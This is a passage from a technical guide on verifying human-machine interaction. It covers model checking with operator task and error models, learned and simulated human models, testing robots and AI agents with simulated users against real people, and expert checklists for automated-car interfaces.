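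Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, whose work the 2013 review covers, made similar comparisons for an autopilot and a cruise control system. They then asked how little a display could show without misleading anyone. Their procedure starts with all the machine's states and merges those the user doesn't need to tell apart, as long as the user can still predict what the machine will do next. The interface has to distinguish the states that remain. For the car above, assistance and automated driving could never be merged, because the user's duty differs between them.

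### Add the operator's procedure

A model of belief describes what a person thinks the machine is doing, but not what the person is trying to do. Human factors engineers already record that goal in a task model when they design controls and training. A task model is a tree that divides a goal into activities and each activity into single actions, such as pressing a key.

Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011), in *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models*, put these trees in a form that a model checker can use. In their notation, each activity can have conditions for starting, repeating and finishing. A label specifies how the activity's parts are to be carried out, for example "all of them, in this order" or "exactly one". At any moment each part is ready, executing or done. Since these are ordinary states, a program can translate the tree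 automatically and combine it with models of the machine and its surroundings.

In one example, a driver with cruise control approaches a traffic light. The property to be proved was that the car is never moving at the junction while the light is red, but the check failed. In the counterexample, the driver reaches the desired speed and switches on cruise control, then accelerates to get ahead of a merging car and stays at the higher speed. When the light turns red, the driver lifts their foot off the accelerator, but the car only slows to the cruise speed and holds it through the junction. The driver followed the modelled procedure throughout. Easing off the accelerator would have been a reasonable way to begin stopping if cruise control had been off, so the failure is closely related to mode confusion, even though the model has no variable for what the driver believes.

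### Generate the operator's mistakes

People also depart from procedures. In *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) had software add mistakes to the task model, because an analyst adding them by hand would check only the mistakes they had thought of. The software replaces each action in the model with a small structure that allows the correct action, no action, a repeat of the action, or any other action the person could take. A counter limits the total number of mistakes. Swapping two neighbouring steps counts as two mistakes, because the person skips a step and then goes back to it.

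They tried this on a model of a radiation therapy machine, loosely based on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine treats shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays, which require about 100 times the beam current. In X-ray mode, a metal spreader must be in the beam to weaken it. The operator types X or E to choose a treatment, presses Enter to confirm the data on the screen, waits for the display to show that the beam is ready, and presses B to fire. The Up key goes back a step.

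The model covered these keys and displays, the beam's power level, the spreader's position, the prescribed treatment and the operator's procedure. The property was

G ¬(beam fires ∧ power at X-ray level ∧ spreader out of place),

which means that the machine never fires an unshielded X-ray beam. With an operator who made no mistakes, the property held. With one mistake allowed, the search found a lethal sequence:

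1. The prescription is for the electron beam, but the operator presses X. The machine sets X-ray power and moves the spreader into place.
2. The operator sees the wrong data on the screen and presses Up to go back.
3. The operator presses E. The spreader moves out, and the power starts to change to the lower level, which takes time.
4. The operator checks the data, which are now correct, and presses Enter.
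5. The display indicates that the beam is ready, although the power is still at the X-ray level.
6. The operator presses B.

The operator noticed the slip, corrected it and did everything right afterwards, but the "ready" message misled them. Bolton and colleagues therefore changed the condition for displaying it, so that the beam counts as ready only when its power level is correct. The property then held with one to four mistakes allowed.

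They also ran the original design with the initial slip ruled out, and the property held. So every fatal path with a single mistake involved pressing X instead of E. Separating those two keys would have made the accident rarer, but changing the "ready" message removed it from the model.

Allowing for mistakes made the search much larger. The original design without mistakes had 1,648 states and took 0.9 seconds to check. The repaired design with one possible mistake had 114,708 states, about 70 times as many, and took 47 seconds. The number of states then grew roughly exponentially with each further mistake. In a separate benchmark, a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory ran out while checking a task of just two actions, when the person had 16 actions to choose from and could make eight mistakes. Today's computers have more memory, but because the growth is exponential, they can handle only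 a few more mistakes. The study recommends starting with one mistake and increasing the number gradually, which makes sense because one was enough to expose the fault.

The software has two gaps that matter for takeover requests. It cannot generate actions that come too early or too late, and late action is the error a time budget is meant to prevent. It also stops searching a path when the procedure offers no next step. A real operator would try something at that point, so the proof does not cover those improvised actions.

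Cognitive models are the main alternative. They represent a person's goals and knowledge, and mistakes follow from these instead of from a list. The 2013 review describes a model of a cash machine user whose main goal is to get money. Getting the cash completes that goal, so the user may leave without their card. In the repaired design, the user has to take the card first. Such a model explains why the mistake happens, which helps a designer choose a repair, but it misses any mistake whose cause the analyst left out.

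### What the proof depends on

A successful check covers every sequence in the model, but it doesn't rule out a programming error in the finished car or a sensor whose behaviour the analyst oversimplified. These problems affect every use of model checking, but engineers can reduce them, for example by generating the product's code from the checked model.

The human part of the model is weaker. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, point out that engineers can model a machine because they are designing it, and its surroundings because they know the field. Human behaviour depends on things like workload, boredom and trust, which are hard to define precisely and impossible to measure directly. The 2013 review adds an objection from the psychologist Donald Norman, who found that people's mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that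 people have trouble running them in their heads. The belief column in the icon table represents a mental model without these defects.

Rushby answered that he was looking for bugs, not proving their absence, so he needed only a belief that a sensible pilot might hold. This is a good defence when a check fails, because a crude model of the person is enough to find a counterexample, and anyone can replay it in a simulator to see whether it is real. The defence is much weaker when a check succeeds. If a maker puts "no error found" into a safety case, the reader has to believe that the modelled user resembles real users in every way that matters to the property. Rushby also argued that searching a simplified model completely usually exposes more problems than testing part of the real system, but his evidence came from hardware and protocols, where nobody has to model a person.

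A maker can limit the damage by assuming as little about people as possible. Bolton and colleagues describe a way to do this. The analyst first lets the person do anything at any time and proves whatever still holds, then adds the procedure, and then adds the mistakes. Some important properties will never pass the first stage, since a pilot who can do anything can crash the aircraft. For the repaired car, G(icon = mode) holds whether the user is watching, reading or asleep, but the claim that the user's belief catches up within *k* steps needs an assumption about how often they look. The safety case should report these two results separately and state a test with people for the second.

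*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an air taxi. An assistant compares three position sensors, warns the pilot when the active one seems unreliable and recommends another. The pilot can agree or disagree. The model represents the pilot as a contract, which is a list of things the rest of the system may count on. One item is that the pilot answers a warning within a given time. The team then broke that item by having the modelled pilot give no answer.

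Two requirements failed. One was that the pilot must answer, so its failure was expected. The other allowed an unreliable sensor to stay in use only if the pilot had disagreed with the warning, the sensor had only just become unreliable, or no reliable one had been available. In the two-step counterexample, the active sensor was unreliable at both steps and a reliable replacement was available at the first, but the system kept the unreliable one because it was still waiting for the pilot. Checking what happens when the person does not respond is probably the most useful single test for any takeover request, and it requires almost no psychology.

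The assistant also learns from the pilot's answers which warnings the pilot wants to see. The formal model includes the messages that make this learning possible, but not the learning itself. A proof about the architecture therefore can't rule out that the assistant learns to withhold a warning the pilot needs. The team then used a flight simulator to study the learning.

### Learn the human model from data or from a simulation

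To address the weakness of hand-written human models, *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2016) proposed learning them from records of behaviour. The method infers how strongly a person prefers each part of a task and uses the result to build a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next state with a certain probability. It then treats the person and a robot as two players in a game and computes the robot's best strategy. The output is a probability instead of a yes or no, which suits human behaviour better. But accidents often begin with rare behaviour, which will be rare or absent in the model if it was rare in the records.

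Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, avoid this problem by learning from a simulated driver, which they can put in any situation. The driver runs on ACT-R, a computer model of human thought that psychologists have tested in many tasks. It perceives, decides and acts in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. In the study, it follows another car in a single lane and chooses how hard to accelerate or brake.

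A learning program tested how the simulated driver responded to different sequences of gaps and built a state machine that gave the same responses. The machine had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each of four gap levels in each state. The researchers then used the model checker UPPAAL to compute a strategy for the car's automation. The automation leaves the driver alone when there is no danger, gives a hint when the risk is low and brakes when it is high. UPPAAL guarantees that the following car never passes the leader before the destination, which on a single lane means that it never hits the leader.

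This guarantee applies to a state machine that only approximates a simulated driver. The researchers made the simulated driver by modifying an ACT-R driver that others had validated. They used random tests, which can miss differences, to check that the state machine matched it, and they added the timing by hand. The state machine always gives the same response to the same history, while people vary, and ACT-R includes random variation to reflect that. The method has a loop for improving the state machine whenever the strategy fails with the full simulated driver, but the researchers had not yet applied it or tested the strategy with people. The study shows that the tools work together on a small problem, but it is not evidence that such a car is safe.

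Other researchers have tried to model beliefs as less definite. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* uses a probabilistic model of what people may believe about the mode of a semi-automated car, so a user could be 70 percent sure that the car is driving itself. Kang and Bolton (2024), in *Designing Safe and Robust Human-machine Interactions with Fuzzy Mental Models*, argue that ordinary state machines miss how vague human beliefs are, and use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Cui, in *A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction with Fuzzy Logic*, proposes a set of patterns of mode confusion for such models and a tool that identifies them. A vague belief is more realistic than a definite one, but researchers still have to find out how vague it is, because a model with an invented figure of 70 percent is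 no better than one that assumes certainty without evidence.

Richer models also have more states, which makes an exhaustive search harder. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) eases the problem by estimating the probability that a property holds. The program runs the model many times at random and counts the runs in which the property holds. By Hoeffding's inequality, *N* = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs are enough to get within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ. An error of at most one percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes 18,445 runs, regardless of the number of states. The estimate does not prove the property, and a fault that occurs once in a million runs will probably not appear, so the method would be a poor choice for the radiation machine.

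*Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does part of the checking while it is in use. The system predicts what will happen next, including how uncertain the person's behaviour is. A monitor computes a range for how well the predictions satisfy a temporal-logic requirement, and the system adjusts its actions accordingly. The designers don't have to foresee every kind of user, but they need predictions with accurate uncertainty estimates. They also lose the main advantage of model checking, which is finding faults before anyone uses the product.

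Researchers could test all these models directly in the same way. For the 13-state driver, they could record real drivers in the same car-following task, feed the recorded gaps to the state machine, and count how often its next move matches theirs. They could then examine the drivers it predicts wrongly, since a model that is right on average may still fail to predict the one driver who doesn't brake. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human-Robot Teams* (2016) studies a robot that hands objects to a person, and combines model checking with simulations and experiments for this kind of comparison.

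## Test with simulated people, and compare the results with real ones

Model checking examines a simplified description of a system. Testing the finished software requires a person, or a program called a simulated user, to answer its questions, take what it hands over and walk in front of its sensors. A simulated user never gets tired and cannot be hurt, but it does only what it was designed or trained to do, so testers need to know how far its results apply to people.

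### Why testers simulate people

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, worked with a Spanish manufacturer whose robots share warehouses and offices with staff. They avoided testing with real people because it is expensive, a collision could injure someone, and it is hard to get a person to perform a specific behaviour on request.

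Simulation also allows far more tests. In the handover study described below, each simulated run took about 69 seconds, so one laptop could finish 500 runs in under ten hours. After a software change, the tester can repeat those 500 runs with identical simulated behaviour, which volunteers could not provide.

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 247 papers on robot testing and classed 43 under simulation and only 13 under real-world testing. Friction, sensor noise and changing surroundings make a real robot behave differently from a simulated one, and the people around it are another source of difference.

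### Four ways to build a simulated person

The simplest simulated person is a script, such as "signal the robot, wait, look at the object, pull". The tester can vary the details at random, or use a model checker to find a sequence that ends in the event to be tested. On its own, a script produces only the behaviour its author thought of. Random variation adds behaviour the author didn't expect, but much of it makes no sense, such as pulling on an object before the robot has picked it up.

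Movement models control how simulated people walk. Wu and colleagues used one called HuNavSim, which combines a behaviour tree with a social force model. The behaviour tree determines what a person does next. The social force model moves people as if forces pulled them towards their goal and pushed them away from obstacles and each other. HuNavSim produces plausible paths, but it doesn't represent whether a person has understood a warning.

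Goal-driven agents can give simulated people reasons for acting. A belief-desire-intention agent, for example, chooses plans that fit its goals and its beliefs about its situation. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (2016) used such agents to generate tests for a robot that works with a person. When the tester changes a belief or goal, the agent produces a new but still sensible sequence of actions. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) compared this method with model checking and random generation on a manufacturing task and a home care scenario. The agents were easier to specify than the model checker's automata and took less computation to run. However, they produced their sequences before the simulation started, so they could not react to the robot. *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software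 in Human-Robot Interactions* (2016) described a plan to run them inside the simulation, where they could. Tests of communication need agents that react, because a person's next action should depend on the message they have just received.

Language models can read and reply to messages, and they often play the customer in tests of software agents. Wu and colleagues used a model that also understands images. They gave it a labelled map, the robot's route and a safety requirement, and asked it for human behaviour that would make the robot break the requirement. The model described a scene, gave each person a task and planned their paths. The simulator ran the scene and returned measurements such as the smallest distance between robot and person, and the model tried again. This approach produced more violations than the baseline method. A search like this can find failures, but it can't estimate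 how often they will happen, because it chooses the simulated people's behaviour to cause them.

### What coverage means for an interaction

In ordinary software testing, coverage is usually the share of the code that the tests run. In interaction testing, it must also include what the person did and which requirements were triggered. Many requirements have the form "if A happens, the system must do B". If A never happens, the requirement can't fail, and a careless tester will report it as passed.

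A thousand simulated users who all respond to a takeover request within five seconds provide no evidence about the earlier requirement that a car begin its own stop when the user ignores the request for ten seconds. The tester should therefore report the number of cases in which the requirement applied next to the number of passes, so that this result appears as "0 of 0" rather than "1,000 of 1,000".

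If a robot checks three signs that a person is ready, each present or absent, there are 2³ = 8 combinations. Cooperative simulated people who always show all three signs test only one of them, leaving out the seven in which the robot must not act.

### A robot that hands over a table leg

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human-Robot Teams*, Matt Webster and colleagues introduced "corroborative" testing. Whenever the formal model, the simulation and the real robot disagreed, they looked for a mistake in a model or a requirement. Other researchers had already combined formal models with simulation, but Webster and colleagues note that some did not plan for contradictory results.

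The robot, BERT 2, is a humanoid upper body that helps a person assemble a table. The person signals it to start. It picks up a table leg, holds it out and says it is ready. The person replies that they are too (an experimenter relayed this by pressing a key), looks at the leg and pulls gently. The robot checks whether the person's head is turned towards the leg, whether there is a pull on its fingers and whether the person's hand is on the leg. It should let go only if all three checks succeed.

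The team wrote eight requirements, based partly on industrial robot standards. A safety requirement rules out something bad, and a liveness requirement means that something good must eventually happen. The table shows the final number of passes for each requirement, out of the cases that tested it.

| Requirement | Kind | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At least 95% of handovers succeed (factory use) or 60% (research use) | Performance | 439 of 500 | 88 of 100 |
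| 2. If the person is not ready, the robot keeps hold | Safety | 53 of 53 | No cases |
| 3. If the person is ready, the robot hands over the leg | Liveness | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| 4. The robot decides within a time limit | Liveness | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| 5. The robot always lets go, decides not to, or times out | Liveness | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| 6. The robot does not close its hand when the person is too close | Safety | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
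| 7. The robot starts at restricted speed | Safety | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| 8. Within 10 cm of the person, the hand moves slower than 250 mm/s | Safety | No cases | 90 of 90 |

For requirement 7, the study's text reports 78 failures on the real robot, but its table reports 78 passes, which is closer to the simulation result.

### How each disagreement corrected something

In the formal model, which came first, the person was always ready and the sensors, for lack of data, were assumed to be right 95 percent of the time. The model gave a success rate of 99.9995 percent. The simulation ran the robot's real control code, and only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, mainly because the leg kept slipping out of the robot's hand, which the formal model had no state for.

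The team also had to correct the simulation's check of requirement 1. The check originally began only after the sensors had reported that the person was ready, so it would have missed a leg dropped on the way. The team changed it to begin when the robot grasps the leg.

Before inviting volunteers, the team had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times. It dropped the leg three times, so the formal model had been too optimistic and the simulator too pessimistic. Ten volunteers then practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, and did ten handovers each. Of the 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg in two, missed the person's pull in seven and lost track of the hand in three.

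The team used these failures to correct the simulator. They gave the objects more realistic physical properties and made the simulated tracking system misplace the leg in 3.1 percent of readings. The missed pulls happened when people pulled more gently than usual, so the team reduced the simulated person's weakest pull from 5 newtons to 1. Without the volunteers, probably nobody would have noticed the mistaken assumption about how gently people might pull. In 500 new simulations, 87.8 percent of handovers succeeded. In one simulation, the control code crashed because the motion planner did not respond in time, a fault that the volunteers' 100 handovers had not revealed.

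When the team put the measured sensor errors into the formal model, its success rate hardly moved. The modelled robot could read its sensors again and again for up to 100 seconds until all three agreed, but the measured rates were errors per handover. With one reading per handover, the result fell to 90.0 percent. Adding dropped legs and the software crash brought it to 88.0 percent:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.88.

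The factors are the chances that the robot feels the pull, locates the hand, keeps its grip and does not crash.

The team adjusted the simulator and the formal model to match the volunteers' failures, so both were almost bound to come close to 88 percent. The agreement between the three final figures (88.0, 87.8 and 88.0 percent) is therefore less impressive than it seems. Predicting the results of ten new volunteers would have been a stricter check. If the 100 handovers with real people were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 80 to 93 percent, which is still enough to conclude that the robot misses the 95 percent target for a factory. The sample also favored the robot, since eight of the ten volunteers were roboticists or robotics students.

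The simulated and real results differed on requirement 3, and the team explained the difference but did not fix it. The simulation counted a person as ready whenever the sensors reported it, so a sensor error could not cause a failure, and the robot passed every time. In the tests on the real robot, observers judged readiness from what the person did, and the robot failed in 10 of 98 cases.

The same definition weakens the evidence for requirement 2, which is probably the most important for communication because it covers a robot that misreads a person. In the 53 simulated cases, the person was ready but the sensors missed it. The volunteers were always ready, so the real robot provided no cases. The formal model gave a probability of 1, but it assumed that the person was always ready and that the sensors never wrongly reported readiness. So none of the three methods tested whether the robot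 would let go too early. A few trials in which a volunteer looks away or touches the leg without taking it would have tested this.

Webster and colleagues suggested extending the method to tests that combine real and simulated hardware, and to reports from robots in use. According to Chur and colleagues, robot developers commonly use simulation during development and real-world tests for validation. That order saves money, but the two kinds of test corroborate each other only when developers feed the real results back into the simulator. In 2026, researchers made a similar comparison for software agents, using language models to simulate the people.

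### Comparing 31 simulators with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models in the role of a customer. It used τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks for software agents, in which a language model normally plays the customer. The customer might want to return an air purifier or change a flight, and the agent has to get the necessary details, follow company policy and update a database. In the study, 451 people in the United States and 31 language models played the customer, and the agent was the same throughout. The people covered all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task.

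They summarised the comparison in an index from 0 to 100. It averages six scores: style, how much information the customer gives and when, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, the agent's success rate, and the ratings the customer gives afterwards. For each feature of behaviour, with value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, the score is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its turns and people were polite in 15.3 percent of theirs, so it scored about 48 for how closely its politeness matched people's. On the whole index, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

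Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. It succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 percent of those with simulators. In the air purifier task, a person typed a bare name and postcode and needed eight turns, while the GPT-4o simulator answered in full sentences and finished in three. People wrote very short messages in 29.0 percent of their turns, compared with 1.0 percent for GPT-4o. When a conversation went badly, people were also more likely to accuse the agent of something, while simulators tended to politely suggest another approach.

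GPT-5.1 also overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55 percent of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18 percent, but it judged task completion slightly more strictly than people did.

People also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic score, which checks the final database. Of the conversations it marked as failures, they judged 70.6 percent to be successes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to overly strict scoring. But some customers may have wrongly believed that their request had gone through, which would be a communication failure by the agent. The percentages can't distinguish between these explanations, so a tester should also ask users what they think the agent did.

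Telling the simulator to behave more like a person lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6 when the researchers tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They asked the model to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did.

The simulators in the study are no longer the strongest models, so these figures may not hold for current ones. But testers can't assume that the gap has closed, because more capable models in the study did not reliably simulate customers more faithfully.

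### Errors that differ between groups of users

An average can hide errors that cancel out. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of the benchmark's retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They had set each task's level by how many times it succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four tasks.

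Their measure of the gap is a calibration error,

Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|,

where *hᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users at level *i*, and *wᵢ* is that level's share of the human conversations. For the US participants it was 15.1 percentage points. Yet the overall success rates were close, at 45.2 percent with people and, by the design of the levels, 50 percent with simulated users. On the hardest tasks, the simulated users had never succeeded, but people succeeded 30.8 percent of the time. On tasks where simulated users succeeded 60 percent of the time, people managed 39.0 percent.

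Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. A simulated user that completes a task one time in ten will still fail it five times in a row with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and the task would then count as having 0 percent success. Rerunning the simulations on the selected tasks would have shown how much of the gap was due to chance. But the selection can't explain the differences between groups of people, because every group faced the same tasks.

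| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two US groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people over 55, at 52.1 percent against 33.4 percent, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Success did not differ by a statistically significant amount between countries. A company that tested only with simulated users would not have found the gap between dialects.

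The choice of simulator also affects an agent's score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If two companies test their agents with different simulators, a difference of this size between their scores could come entirely from the simulators.

Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. With simulated users, the agent alone caused 48.9 percent of the failures and the user 40.0 percent. With people, the agent caused 24.5 percent and the user 62.2 percent. Many of the failures with people involved ambiguity, misunderstanding or partly followed instructions, which a test of communication should find. A developer who relied on the simulation would fix the agent's execution errors but might never learn that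 customers were confused.

### Better simulators and better checks on them

Training a simulator on real conversations is an alternative to prompting a general model. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes user models trained this way that substantially lowered the apparent performance of assistants because they were less cooperative. But a lower score does not prove that a simulator is more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four specialised models that also lowered the agent's success rate, and they attributed this to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

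In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 88,000 technical support chats. Volunteers compared whole conversations without knowing which were real. They rated the best model's conversations almost as realistic as the real ones, and those of GPT-4o-mini, a general model, as the least realistic. Yet a classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones still recognised the best model's with 97.7 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent by chance. Each conversation may seem natural even when the collection as a whole has the wrong mix of customers. When GPT-4o-mini was used as an automatic judge, it rated its own conversations as more coherent than the real ones, so a model's ratings are a poor substitute for either human raters or a classifier.

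A simulated user can also fail to follow its instructions. If the task says the customer will accept only a refund, and the simulated customer accepts a voucher, the test no longer measures what its author intended. *UserProxyBench* (2026) measured such failures separately from realism and found that the most common one hardly shows up in the agent's score.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested the checks by planting ten faults in a simulated user, such as pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work or favouring one agent. Three earlier sets of checks each detected five or six of the faults, and the index from the 451-person study detected none. None of the four detected the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking.

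Their own set of checks tests, at three levels, whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as a trusted reference, whether they behave like real users as a population, and whether each one keeps the goals, constraints and manner of the person it represents. It detected all ten faults, but the same team chose the faults and designed the checks, so others should repeat the test with faults of their own. The population-level results can also be misleading, because the simulated users talked for longer than real ones and cutting their conversations short made them look more realistic. When the team applied the checks to six simulators and 351 real sessions, no simulator came first at all three levels.

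### What to simulate and what to repeat with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues still defend simulation for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. They recommend using simulators to compare agents first, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The argument is reasonable, since an error that raises every agent's score equally does not change their ranking. But a simulator that favours one agent could change it, and their human study could not test for this because it used only one agent.

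Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, propose three tiers of evaluation. Evaluators first test the AI system alone for basic abilities, then with simulated partners while designers are still changing how it works with people, and finally with real participants before deployment. Simulated partners are used only for screening because they probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion, bias and the variety of real users. The table applies this division to particular claims.

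| Claim | What simulated people can support | What real people must add |
|---|---|---|
| The system omits a message after a certain sequence of events | The claim itself, once a tester has reproduced the fault on the real system | Nothing |
| Version B works better than version A | A provisional ranking | Tests of both versions on a smaller set of cases |
| 80 percent of users succeed | A first guess | A measured success rate |
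| The system works equally well for different groups | Little | A sample from each group |
| Users notice and understand a message | Little | A study with users |

None of these studies sets a fixed share of cases to repeat with people, and a share would be the wrong rule. The precision of a comparison depends mostly on the number of repeated cases, not on how many simulations came before. Suppose the tester runs each selected case once with a simulated user and once with a person, and the outcomes differ in a share *D* of cases. To estimate the gap in success rates to within *m*, with 95 percent confidence, the tester needs at most about

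*n* = 1.96² × *D* / *m*²

cases. If *D* is 0.35, this gives about 135 cases for a margin of ten percentage points and about 540 for five. The number is the same after 1,000 simulations or 100,000. A claim about a particular group of users needs that many cases from that group.

The tester can then use the gap to correct the simulated result. Hullman, Broska and Sun (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish this statistical calibration from attempts to make simulated people interchangeable with real ones through better prompts or training. They consider those attempts useful for exploration but not for confirming a result. The simplest calibration adds the measured gap to the simulated average. Suppose simulated users succeed in 78 percent of 1,000 cases. In 100 other cases, simulated users succeed 80 percent of the time and real people 65 percent. The corrected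 estimate is 78 + (65 − 80) = 63 percent.

The correction improves precision only if the simulated outcomes match the real ones case by case. With the 100 people alone, the standard error would be about 4.8 percentage points. If the paired outcomes differ in 19 of the 100 cases, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.3 points, a small gain. If they differ in 35, the standard error rises to 5.9 points, which is worse than using the 100 people alone.

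A practical procedure follows from this:

1. Before any test, list the claims that the results have to support, and the groups of users each one covers.
2. Run the simulations with at least two different simulators. Record how many cases tested each requirement, and add cases where the number is zero.
3. Plant faults in the simulated users, such as a wrong goal or approval of broken work, and confirm that the checks detect them.
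4. Choose cases at random from every difficulty level and group, including cases that the simulated users passed, because a cooperative simulator hides failures there.
5. Have people do the same cases with the same version of the system, and compare success at each level, behaviour, and what users believe happened.
6. Correct the simulator or the requirement where they differ, and test the corrected simulator on people whose results did not help to correct it.

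## Inspect the interface and test it with users

Experts should inspect the interface and remove obvious faults, such as text that is too small, before any participant sees it. User tests are needed to show whether people notice and understand a message, but each participant can see the interface for the first time only once, and these faults would waste that first look. *User studies for the evaluation of human-machine-interaction with partial automated driving functions*, a report from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, also puts expert inspection before user tests for Level 2 cars.

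### Inspect with a checklist

The 20-item checklist for human-machine interfaces (HMIs) in *Checklist for Expert Evaluation of HMIs of Automated Vehicles* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2020) summarises standards, design guidelines and experiments. The items help experts check whether a Level 3 car communicates NHTSA's five states, and most also suit Level 2. BMW, which employs several of the researchers, paid for the method's development.

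| Subject | What the items ask for |
|---|---|
| Mode | The car displays its mode continuously, makes every change noticeable, and prevents people from switching modes by accident |
| Position and legibility | Urgent information appears near the driver's line of sight, with enough contrast and large enough text |
| Words and symbols | Messages are short, avoid technical language and use standard symbols |
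| Colour | At most five colours, with their usual meanings, plus a second cue for colour-blind drivers |
| Sound and vibration | Signals attract attention without startling anyone, and urgent ones use more than one sense |
| Warnings and faults | A warning directs the eyes to the danger; after a sensor failure, the display gives the consequences and what the driver must do |

The Royal Majesty's receiver would have failed the last of these. "DR" and "SOL" indicated a condition, but not its consequences or what the officer should do. An inspector at the main console would have found no message.

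Schömig and colleagues recommend having two experts with no experience of the car inspect the interface. One drives while the other gives instructions and takes notes, and then they swap seats and repeat the drive. This lets both experts use the controls while someone is always free to write down first impressions right away. They go through every mode and every change of mode. Each expert independently rates every item as a major concern, a minor concern, no concern, not applicable or in need of measurement. They then compare their ratings and agree on a final one for each item, with the help of a third expert if necessary.

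A second rater also finds faults that the first misses. If two experts each have a 60 percent chance of spotting a fault independently, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one of them will (1 − 0.4² = 0.84). The real gain is probably smaller, because experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things. The separate ratings are worth keeping, since a joint rating of "no concern" can hide one expert's major concern.

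### What the 2019 workshop found

Fourteen specialists tried the checklist in Santa Fe, New Mexico, in June 2019. They used two production cars with Level 2 systems, a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot and a Cadillac with Super Cruise. The organisers drove for safety and insurance reasons, so the specialists, riding as passengers, could not follow the full method. The workshop was meant to improve the checklist, not to rate the cars, so it provides no evidence about which car's interface was clearer or how often two raters agree.

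The specialists considered two very different interfaces. The Tesla displayed its mode only on the central touch screen, while the Cadillac used the instrument panel and a light bar on the steering wheel. If the Cadillac's driver looked away for too long, the light flashed green and then turned red. According to the checklist, green should mean normal operation, so an inspector could reasonably object to a green warning. It would take a user study to find out whether drivers actually misread it.

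The specialists thought that technicians with instruments should measure contrast, text size, sound and distance from the line of sight, at least late in development. They also found that the checklist had no item on complexity, such as the number of modes and how they connect, and agreed that experts could judge complexity. The organisers decided to add one, along with an item on what a warning should contain. They postponed an item on animated pictures of the surrounding traffic because nobody knew whether these help or distract drivers.

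Experts turned out to know too much about a system to judge well how easily other people learn it. This limits inspection more generally. For example, an expert who checks the drop from Level 3 to Level 2 knows about the drop and looks for the new icon, while a customer may not know there is anything to look for. The workshop also left trust, acceptance and the effects of different control layouts to user studies.

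### Set up the study

Participants should be people who might buy, rent or borrow the car, and none of them should work for its maker. The tester tells them only that they will use a car with automated driving and driver assistance, without explaining the icons or their duties, because many real users will never receive an explanation. If the maker relies on the manual, a second group should read it first. The difference between the groups measures how much the manual helps.

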